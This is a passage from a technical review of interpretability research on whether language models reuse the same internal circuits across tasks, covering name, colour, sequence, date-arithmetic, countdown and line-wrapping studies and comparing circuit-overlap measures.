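Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 rules out "John" because it occurs twice, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

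This prediction about an unmodified model on new inputs was correct but fairly weak. The circuit gave reason to expect that performance would fall, but not by how much or on which prompts, and the authors admit that someone could have found these examples without it. The inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis hadn't covered.

### The same steps with coloured objects

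GPT-2 Small was poor at the second task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. They first traced the name circuit again in this model and found the same types of head. The most important difference was that the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model get the right answer. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 prompts.

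The second task, Colored Objects, asks for the colour of an object in a list. Each prompt starts with one solved example, followed by a new question. In one prompt, the new question describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the new question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its circuit has three steps:

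1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads attend to the first "pencil" or the token after it.
2. At the last token of the prompt, content gatherer heads attend mainly to the second "pencil" and to the word "color" in the question. They bring information about which object the question is about to the position where the model must answer.
3. Mover heads attend to the three colour words and raise the logit of whichever one they attend to most.

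To test the second step, the researchers stopped three content gatherer heads from attending to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9%. Blocking attention to "pencil" alone also lowered accuracy to about chance, but blocking attention to "color" did not, perhaps because the solved example already shows that the answer is a colour.

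Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to control what the mover heads copy. In the name task, the repeated word is the one to avoid, and inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from it. In the colour task, the repetition marks the object the question is about, and content gatherer heads steer the mover heads towards the right answer. Merullo and colleagues call the two processes remarkably similar, which is fair for the first and last steps. But the middle step determines which answer the model gives, and it uses different heads with the opposite effect.

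### Comparing the two circuits

Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. This gave 29 heads for the names task and 28 for the colours task, with 25 in both. The other four heads in the names circuit were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the other three in the colours circuit were the content gatherer heads. The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, so their Jaccard index is 25/32, or 0.78.

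If the heads in each circuit were chosen at random from the model's 384, the two circuits would share about two heads (28 × 29 / 384), for an index of about 0.04. That baseline is too low, because some heads may rarely matter for any task. But even if both circuits' heads came from the same pool of 100, only about eight would be shared by chance. The shared heads also do similar things in both tasks, which is better evidence of reuse than the count alone.

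The researchers used another task to show that two circuits don't always overlap this much. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had traced how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Seven attention heads bring the "32" to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP blocks then raise the logits of larger numbers. Two of those seven heads are also in the model's name circuit, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance.

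Merullo and colleagues traced the year task again in GPT-2 Medium and found nine heads and nine MLP blocks. Four of the heads were also in the colour circuit and three were in the name circuit. The four shared with the colour circuit account for the 22% overlap mentioned earlier. For heads alone, the Jaccard index is 0.12 with the colour circuit and 0.09 with the name circuit. Both are above chance, mostly because all three tasks use induction heads, but far below the overlap between names and colours.

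The figure of 0.78 is still a poor guide to how much reuse to expect in general. The researchers were already studying Colored Objects and chose it because its strategy looked like the one in the name circuit, so the result shows that substantial reuse is possible but not how common it is. They say they can't confirm whether the circuit is general beyond the tasks they studied. The contrast with the year task may also be unusual, since Li and Subramani later found that unrelated tasks had heavily overlapping component circuits in newer models.

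The comparison covers only attention heads, so an MLP block could be essential to one task and irrelevant to the other without affecting the overlap. Merullo and colleagues say that MLP blocks play almost no part in either task, but this is hard to reconcile with an earlier result from GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP block after the first without much harm to the name task, but the model failed when they removed all of them at once.

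The overlap also depends on the 2% threshold, which Merullo and colleagues chose as the smallest that would include all the heads they had identified in both circuits. It selects the same number of heads at each stage regardless of their effects, so a head with a minor effect counts as much as the most important one. In the colour task, a single mover head contributed 28% of the logit difference, while another that mattered a lot for names was less important there. A measure that weighted heads by their effects could give quite a different figure. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also found less overlap in larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, only five heads were among the ten most important for both tasks.

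### Repairing the coloured-objects circuit

The most informative experiment used the parts that seemed to be missing from the colour circuit. The three inhibition heads were active on colour prompts, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. The negative mover head attended almost entirely to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these four heads had the right information, they should help with colours as they do with names.

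They therefore set where the four heads attended at the last token of the prompt. If the answer was "blue", they split each head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow". Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

We shouldn't conclude much from the accuracy alone. The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads at the wrong ones, so they gave the model a very strong hint. The result for the negative mover head is also nearly automatic, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. We would expect directing it at both wrong answers to help, however the rest of the circuit worked.

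The changes in later heads are much better evidence. In the name task, inhibition heads change where the mover heads attend. If they do the same job with colours, directing them at "black" and "yellow" should make the mover heads attend less to those words. Merullo and colleagues tested this, limiting the comparison to the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. The mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. The heads that originally affected the output most also tended to gain the most.

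This successful prediction across tasks is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads form a module that still works in very different text. A control that directed other heads in the same layers at the wrong colours would make the evidence stronger.

But it was a prediction about an intervention, the most modest of the four kinds described earlier. Nobody used the name circuit to forecast how the unmodified model would do on colour questions, and such a forecast would probably have been wrong. GPT-2 Medium got about half of the colour questions wrong because it didn't properly use its module for rejecting wrong options. Someone who knew that it had this module and never failed with names could reasonably have expected it to do well with colours too. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question names reaches the last token too late for the inhibition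 heads to use. That seems plausible, since the main content gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, but they didn't test it.

In a follow-up that came closer to explaining ordinary behaviour, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) studied what the inhibition heads send to the mover heads in GPT-2 Small. They split the heads' weight matrices into components that can each write along only one direction in the residual stream. For most inhibition heads, one or two components carried most of the signal. They could switch a mover head's attention from the first name to the second by replacing an inhibition head's output with different points along one such direction. The signal encoded a position in the list, whatever the names were.

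They then gave the model a list of objects, followed by the same objects in a different order with one missing, and asked for the missing one. They varied three of these components together, which gave them a three-dimensional space. Different regions of it made the mover head attend to different items in the list. As the list grew, the regions became smaller, and at around ten items they started to break up.

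When the researchers set the components to the region for the right item, accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. The researchers were again supplying information about the answer. The crowded space could explain why the unmodified model gets worse as lists get longer, but the researchers already knew about that pattern and were looking for its cause. A stronger test would use the regions to predict which items the model will miss in untested lists.

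### Circuits for years and sequences

To predict behaviour from a circuit, a researcher also has to know which prompts activate it. Hanna and colleagues tested the year circuit on other prompts where a larger number should follow. With everything outside the circuit disabled, the model kept 98.8% of its performance on sentences about something that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on sentences about a range of prices. On a plain list of increasing years it kept 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when they added another MLP block and two more heads to the circuit.

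The model also used the circuit where it shouldn't. Given a sentence about something that ended in 1732 and started in "17", it used the same circuit and wrongly predicted numbers above 32. With "1732 is smaller than 17", the circuit would have given a correct answer, but the model used different heads and MLP blocks and repeated "32". To predict these answers, a researcher would need to know what the circuit computes and also that GPT-2 uses it for sentences about a time span, including those that give the end year first, but not for a direct statement about which number is smaller.

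Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for reuse across tasks that obviously share an abstraction. They had GPT-2 Small continue sequences of digits, number words and months. In a typical prompt, three people were born in February, March and April, and the model had to give the next person's month. To find each circuit, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced performance to below 80% of the full model's.

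All three circuits contained the same four important heads. One detects repetition in general, not just in sequences. Another attends from one member of a sequence to an earlier one, but only when the members are in order. A third brings this information to the end of the prompt, and the fourth attends to the most recent member and promotes the next one. An MLP block in the same layer as the fourth head appears to be mainly responsible for finding the next member, since the model usually doesn't favour the right answer until after that block. Removing any one of the four heads reduced performance by at least 27% on every task.

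Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks with the rest of the model disabled. They measured how far the logit of the next member exceeded that of the current one, and the table gives this score as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit left running | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
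| Names (Mary and John) | −7% | −16% | −9% |

This tests reuse more directly than counting shared heads, because it measures whether one task's circuit can do another task. It also shows that reuse can work much better in one direction than in the other, which a Jaccard index would miss. The digit circuit handles months well, but the month circuit does less than half as well as the full model on digits. The name circuit fails on all three tasks, so the high scores aren't just what any working circuit would get. However, the score compares only two tokens, so a circuit could do well on it even if its top prediction were a third, wrong token.

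The head that promotes the next member of a sequence usually promotes the next number when given a number, but it doesn't promote months when given a month. Given "February", it sometimes promotes "third". The head may therefore work with positions in a sequence, while other parts of the model turn "third" into "March". If so, it does the same job in all three tasks, but it would be wrong to say that it finds the next month.

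The researchers found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. Removing the 80 to 90 heads in any of its sequence circuits ruined at least 92% of its answers to two-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 33% and 20% when they removed 100 random heads. This suggests that arithmetic and sequence tasks share parts, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers set the heads' outputs to zero, which can do unrelated damage, and they left the 16 heads common to all three sequence circuits out of the random sets. If some of those 16 are necessary for almost any task, the comparison would exaggerate the link with arithmetic.

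A smaller experiment avoids some of this problem by removing only the three most important heads. When asked which month it would be after a given number of months, the model then got wrong 37% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 13% when three random heads were removed. This effect is much smaller than the earlier one, but it is easier to attribute to the sequence heads.

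## Shared subcircuits in larger models: addition and counting down

Lan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B which month comes a given number of months after another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model of similar size, answers the same question. It also tested weekdays and hours, and compared all three tasks with plain sums such as "6+8=".

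Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out which month is six months after August by turning the month into a number, doing an ordinary base-10 sum, and converting the result back into a month. There was good reason to expect separate mechanisms for months and weekdays instead. Language models represent the months as points around a circle, in calendar order, and the weekdays around another. Small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, also compute with circles. Llama could therefore have found the month by moving six places round a circle of twelve, but it would have needed a circle of seven for days.

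### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

They wrote this hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For "six months after August", the steps are:

1. Convert August to its number, 8. Months have a cycle length of 12.
2. Add the offset: 6 + 8 = 14.
3. Divide by 12 and keep the remainder, 2.
4. Convert 2 back to a month, February.

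The cycle length is 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours. Plain sums need only the second step.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find these variables inside Llama. This method trains a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping activations along only those directions between two prompts changes the answer as the causal model predicts. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

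The results for all four tasks pointed to the MLP block in layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the prompt. Just before this block, the researchers could swap the starting month, day or hour separately from the offset, with 93–99% success on pairs held back from training. Just after it, success at swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the result. For plain sums, swapping one of the two numbers before the block worked only about 60% of the time.

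The experiments across tasks are better evidence, because a search trained to produce an effect may find directions that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers took the result of "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, expecting "February". These transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly unaided. The researchers also inserted results from month questions into plain sums. "Six months after August" made Llama output 14, and two questions with the answer "March" gave 3 or 15, depending on which was the underlying sum. Llama never answered with a month, and it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

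The adder uses circles suited to base-10 numbers rather than months or days. On a circle with period T, the sum s is at an angle of 360° × s/T. Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the period-10 circle, 4, 14 and 24 are all at 144°. The period-100 circle separates them, but neighbours such as 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart and hard to distinguish. The period-2 circle puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected.

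The circles may also explain why some answers were 100 too high. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and a model needs some other signal to tell them apart. Feucht and colleagues suspect that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small.

About 0.2% of the block's neurons, 28 in all, account for most of its contribution to these tasks. The researchers chose them by how strongly their outputs point along the result directions for plain sums. By the same threshold, 16 of the 28 matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours, and only one neuron outside the set matters for any of these tasks.

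Each neuron in this block multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which lets it combine two numbers. For one period-5 neuron in the hours task, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron therefore responds to sums such as 15 + 6, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The outputs of the neurons for each period add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle.

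The table shows accuracy after the researchers set either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the block to zero. Offsets are limited to one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | 28 neurons off | All others in the block off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

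Losing all of the other 14,000 or so neurons does much less harm than losing these 28, which makes them a strong control for unrelated damage. A test on a task that doesn't need addition is still missing, and would show whether the adder is separable from the rest of the model.

When the researchers moved weekday results into plain sums, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. They corrected for this in later experiments, but say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

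Knowing about the adder doesn't help us much in predicting Llama's ordinary answers. On month questions, Llama is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but its accuracy falls to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger sums. When the researchers moved the results of wrongly answered month questions into plain sums, Llama gave the correct sum 63% of the time. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, it would compute that twenty months after October is month 30, then fail to convert 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the conversion works.

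The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Accuracy on months fell from 81% to 19% when the question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth, a drop we could not have predicted from the adder.

### Can this be the same model that uses a "bag of heuristics"?

Researchers disagree about whether language models do arithmetic with a proper algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic accounts. The main heuristic account is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied four models, including Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model with the adder.

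They patched individual neurons on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance from layer 16 onwards. Most of these neurons seemed to follow a narrow rule. One was active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular remainders or to patterns of digits. Each rule adds a little to the logits of many numbers, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because more rules raise it, or raise it more strongly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

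To test this, the researchers used the numbers in each prompt to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons for those rules. As predicted, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A neuron that responds when a sum leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and it is also the kind of neuron that makes up the period-5 circle. A neuron with a long period is active over a broad range of sums, so it could easily look as if it follows a range rule. The neurons look like a collection of rules when we examine them individually, but their summed outputs perform addition.

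The two papers disagree mainly about how well organised the collection is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules and regard circular codes as only part of the explanation. Feucht and colleagues found clear organisation, but in one layer and mostly for small sums. Their 28 neurons are also few compared with the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues examined for each operation, and Llama still got 24% of sums right without those 28.

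The adder is probably an orderly part of a messier system. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is normal for language models, because several mechanisms of uneven reliability often contribute to the same answer. We also shouldn't expect every model to have the same mixture of mechanisms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that small changes in training, such as a different optimiser, can change how a model trained from scratch represents single-token sums.

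In a third study, *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found another kind of organisation in Llama-3-8B, with groups of neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds digits. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, but gave the units neurons their values from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should be 573. Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. This fits with the adder, since a number's position on the period-10 circle depends only on its last digit. But the groups were far from compact, since about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, and the main tests avoided sums with a carry.

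These studies also suggest that the module is for addition rather than arithmetic in general. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 neurons most sensitive to each digit in addition and in subtraction, and found only 9–20% overlap. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Llama may therefore need different neurons for questions like "four months before July", but Feucht and colleagues didn't test these. The form of the question seems to matter less than the operation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found many of the same neurons involved in symbolic sums, word problems and Python code.

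If arithmetic depends on a patchwork of rules, gaps in those rules might predict errors. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems that the model got wrong, but their total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The strength of the rules therefore seems to matter more than their number, though the difference was too small to be much use for forecasting.

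### Addition in text that isn't about arithmetic

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found addition in much less obvious contexts than months and hours when they traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced one another in producing a particular output.

The graph for "36+59" had two main paths. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum of roughly 92. The other used a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. This looks like a mixture of approximate and exact rules, much as the other accounts suggest.

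The researchers then checked where else the "6 plus 9" feature was active. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It was also active in academic references. The journal *Polymer* gives each year's volume the next number, and volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

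That intervention shows that Claude used the same addition step for a bare sum and a publication date. Someone choosing pairs of tasks to compare would probably not have thought of academic references. But Claude must also detect that a reference calls for addition and select the numbers to add. The researchers left explaining this for future work, and without that explanation we can't use the feature to predict what Claude will do with a new kind of table.

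### Three heads that count down

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) started with one task and then looked for others that used the same subcircuit. For the first task, they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the target was under 11 words, nearly all its sentences were exactly the right length.

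To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers pair prompts that ask for different lengths but the same final word. Suppose one asks for six words and the other for ten, and the model's two sentences begin with the same five words. The researchers stop the ten-word sentence after the fifth word and replace the activation at "-word", the token after the number in the prompt, with its value from the six-word prompt. If this activation carries the target length, the model should now be more likely to finish the sentence, and the logit for the final word, "telescope", should rise.

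It rose sharply when they patched at layers from about 4 to 18, and hardly at all when they patched at later layers. Later positions must therefore get the target length from this token by layer 18. In layer 18, only three attention heads carried a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to the rest of the sentence. Head 28 was most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 in the middle and head 30 at the end. Their combined output grew steadily and peaked just before the final word, whatever the target length.

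The patching is good evidence of where the target is, but the evidence that these heads count down comes from watching their activity. A direct test would be to switch them off and check whether the sentences come out the wrong length.

The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. Given two random strings of equal length and the start of a third, it predicted that the third would end at about the same length. When the researchers patched the tokens that closed the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model ended the third string close to the shorter length. The closing tokens therefore carry the inferred target, but the patch replaced everything at those tokens, so it doesn't isolate the part that the three heads read.

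To compare stated and inferred targets, the researchers looked at the key vectors that the heads match their queries against. They took keys from requests for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind with the most similar key. If ten words matched 30 characters, for example, 20 words should match about 60. For every pair of prompt types, a straight line accounted for 93–97% of the variation (r² between 0.93 and 0.97). The heads apparently receive much the same kind of signal whether the target is in words, characters or DNA bases, and whether or not the prompt states it.

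### Line-wrapping and a visual illusion

Two of the three authors already knew this pattern from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose earlier lines were up to 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, it won't fit, so the model should start a new line.

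Claude represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream. It represents the width of the earlier lines along a similar curve. Attention heads called boundary heads transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head's query then matches the key for the line width when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output estimates the space left more precisely than any single head's output could.

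The researchers confirmed that the curve matters by removing those six dimensions, which greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation for the current count with the average for another count also changed whether the model broke the line.

Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama. Its keys for target length and queries for current position also form curves, and for two of the three heads they match best when position equals length. The third matches positions with somewhat longer targets, so it becomes active earlier. This alignment between keys and queries is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the faint extra bands of similarity that both models show between numbers that are far apart. The bands are weak evidence because Gurnee and colleagues showed that they appear whenever a long series of values has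 to fit into a few dimensions.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined four other ordered quantities, including indentation and bracket depth, in three smaller models. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, but less orderly representations when it had to combine information from several positions.

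Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict a mistake. They checked what else the character-counting heads do and noticed that in git diffs, which list changes to code, some of them attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. This makes sense in a diff, where the relevant text may start after the marker. But it suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose would draw the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupt the count, much as arrowheads at the ends of a line can change how long it looks.

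The researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the line length. The heads attended to it as expected, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. They also tried 180 two-character sequences in the same position. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few others, such as ">>" and "||", were also very disruptive. Most of these come from code or act as separators. Sequences that distracted the heads more also tended to affect the prediction more.

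This forecast of how an unmodified model would behave on an unusual input was more specific than the earlier one about repeating "Mary". The researchers named a string, explained which heads it would affect and why, and checked that those heads responded. But they didn't predict the size of the effect or name the other disruptive sequences in advance.

### Searching for uses instead of choosing tasks

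Researchers found the illusion by checking where else a known set of heads is active, and Dunefsky and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They averaged the attention output of layer 18 at a fixed distance from the end of the model's sentences, then subtracted the average at other positions to get a probe, a direction that should be strongly active when a sequence is about to end. They ran such probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. Another language model summarised the passages that scored highly, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones.

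The probes were active near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in text tables and SHA-256 hashes, which are 64-character codes. They were also active in haikus, lists of coin tosses and numbers rounded to a fixed number of digits. The researchers also found DNA sequences in this search, which gave them the idea for their experiments with repeated strings.

A search can find uses that nobody had thought of and show what they have in common. In this case, it suggests that the heads deal with approaching the end of something of known length, rather than with sentences or words in particular. Comparing two tasks can't reveal this kind of breadth, especially when researchers choose the tasks because they are similar, as Merullo and colleagues did.

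The search is much less informative about how common such reuse is. The researchers chose the examples by hand and didn't report how many passages activated the probes for unrelated reasons. The search would also miss text in which Llama counts down by other means. The probes read the output of the whole attention layer, so heads other than the three could also activate them. Apart from the repeated strings, the researchers didn't intervene on any of the new examples, so we don't know whether Llama needs the three heads to end a tweet or a haiku.

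The heads also depend on other parts of the model to supply a target. When a news article quotes a tweet, Llama has to detect that the tweet has begun, often without an explicit marker, and retrieve the usual limit of 280 characters. If it misclassifies the tweet as an ordinary quotation, the heads may have no target to count down to, or the wrong one.

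## Surveys of many tasks at once: do circuits separate by task?

Researchers chose most of the tasks compared so far because they suspected a shared mechanism, so those comparisons can't show how common reuse is. Two larger studies from 2026 compared many kinds of tasks, and their results seem to contradict each other. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are much the same for every task, so removing one task's circuit harms performance on other tasks about as much as on that one. Han and colleagues found that models use largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

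The contradiction comes mostly from the different sizes of the parts, because Li and Subramani also found that circuits made of neurons separate by task. But few of the neurons in their circuits recurred from one prompt to the next, a different problem that Han and colleagues' method couldn't detect.

### Component circuits recur but aren't specific

Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They scored each model's parts with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is the version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. RelP also multiplies a change in activation by a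 gradient, but simplifies how the gradient passes back through the model, for example by treating attention weights as constants.

They defined each prompt's circuit as the highest-scoring 10% of parts, and the task's circuit as every part that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

Consistency is the number of components in the task's circuit divided by the number in a single prompt's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt's circuit has 70 components. About 62 met the threshold for Boolean expressions, so consistency was 89%. Li and Subramani call this Reuse@P, where P is the threshold, but it measures reuse across examples of one task rather than across different tasks.

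Necessity is the extra accuracy a model loses from removing the circuit instead of a random set of parts, divided by its original accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, 70% after removing a random set, and 30% after removing the circuit. The extra loss is 40 points, so necessity is 40/80, or 0.5.

The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy drops when the model loses that task's own circuit than when it loses another task's circuit, on average. If the drops are 50 points and 20 points, the gap is 30 points.

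| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

A component circuit therefore looks like a stable description of one task, but it describes the other tasks about equally well. Neuron circuits do distinguish between tasks, but they leave out most of what any single prompt uses. The RelP component circuits also had low necessity, since removing them did little more damage than removing random parts.

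The component circuits are large, which makes their lack of specificity less surprising. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the average EAP-IG circuit, which usually contains more than 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that much of a model should make it fail at almost any task, whichever task the circuit came from.

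Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into the parts that both tasks used and the parts that only one used, then removed each set separately. Removing the parts that only one task used usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. If a circuit consisted of shared modules plus some parts for one task, removing the single-task parts should mostly harm that task. Li and Subramani suggest that the single-task parts may be noise from the attribution method, or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

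Addition was the exception. Removing the parts unique to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This result fits the compact adder that Feucht and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, and suggests that at least some operations depend on particular parts.

The Mary-and-John task was a different kind of exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't change the model's accuracy. Li and Subramani's experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. When they removed the 256 features that recurred across prompts, the model still got every answer right. But when they removed the features that mattered most for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by at least 12, which means its probability fell to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original value. They conclude that the recurring features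 represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the prompt.

Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Their mean consistency in this model was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the improvement. Components had at least 91% consistency on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect.

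High consistency doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a good method. Li and Subramani followed component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, counting only parts that appeared in at least 95% of prompts. Consistency was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens. Most of the drop came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and consistency stayed at or below 26% for the rest of the main training stage. The model was close to chance on addition, science questions and colour questions for most of that stage, so the early circuits were consistent before it could do those tasks.

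### How much of the overlap is chance?

The component circuits overlap heavily, but many of them contain so many MLP blocks that heavy overlap is almost unavoidable. The table compares the number of components shared by two EAP-IG circuits with the number expected for random circuits with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The expected numbers follow from the circuit sizes Li and Subramani report.

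| Model | Average circuit size | Shared by two circuits | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 30 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 59 | 33 |

For Gemma, chance explains nearly all the overlap. In the other two models, circuits share almost twice as many components as we would expect by chance, and much of the excess is heads. Two circuits in Llama-3.2-3B could share at most about 18 MLP blocks on average, even if the smaller set of blocks always lay entirely inside the larger one. At least 12 of the 30 shared components must therefore be heads, compared with about two expected by chance.

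Relative to chance, neuron circuits overlap more than component circuits do, even though their Jaccard index is much lower. The EAP-IG neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B contain about 2,100 neurons on average, and two of them share about 100. Random circuits of the same sizes would share 15, about a seventh as many. This comparison treats all neurons as equally likely to be chosen, so the excess could come from neurons that matter for almost any text.

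### Two methods find different circuits

The choice of attribution method affects a component circuit more than the choice of task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same model and task overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56.

The 0.56 is largely due to the Gemma models, where overlap is nearly automatic. In the Llama models, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap less, by between 0.15 and 0.45. One reason is that EAP-IG tends to choose more MLP blocks than RelP. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up 33% of the EAP-IG circuit for colour questions, compared with 18% of the RelP circuit. The methods also choose different neurons, and their neuron circuits overlapped by more than 0.3 only on addition.

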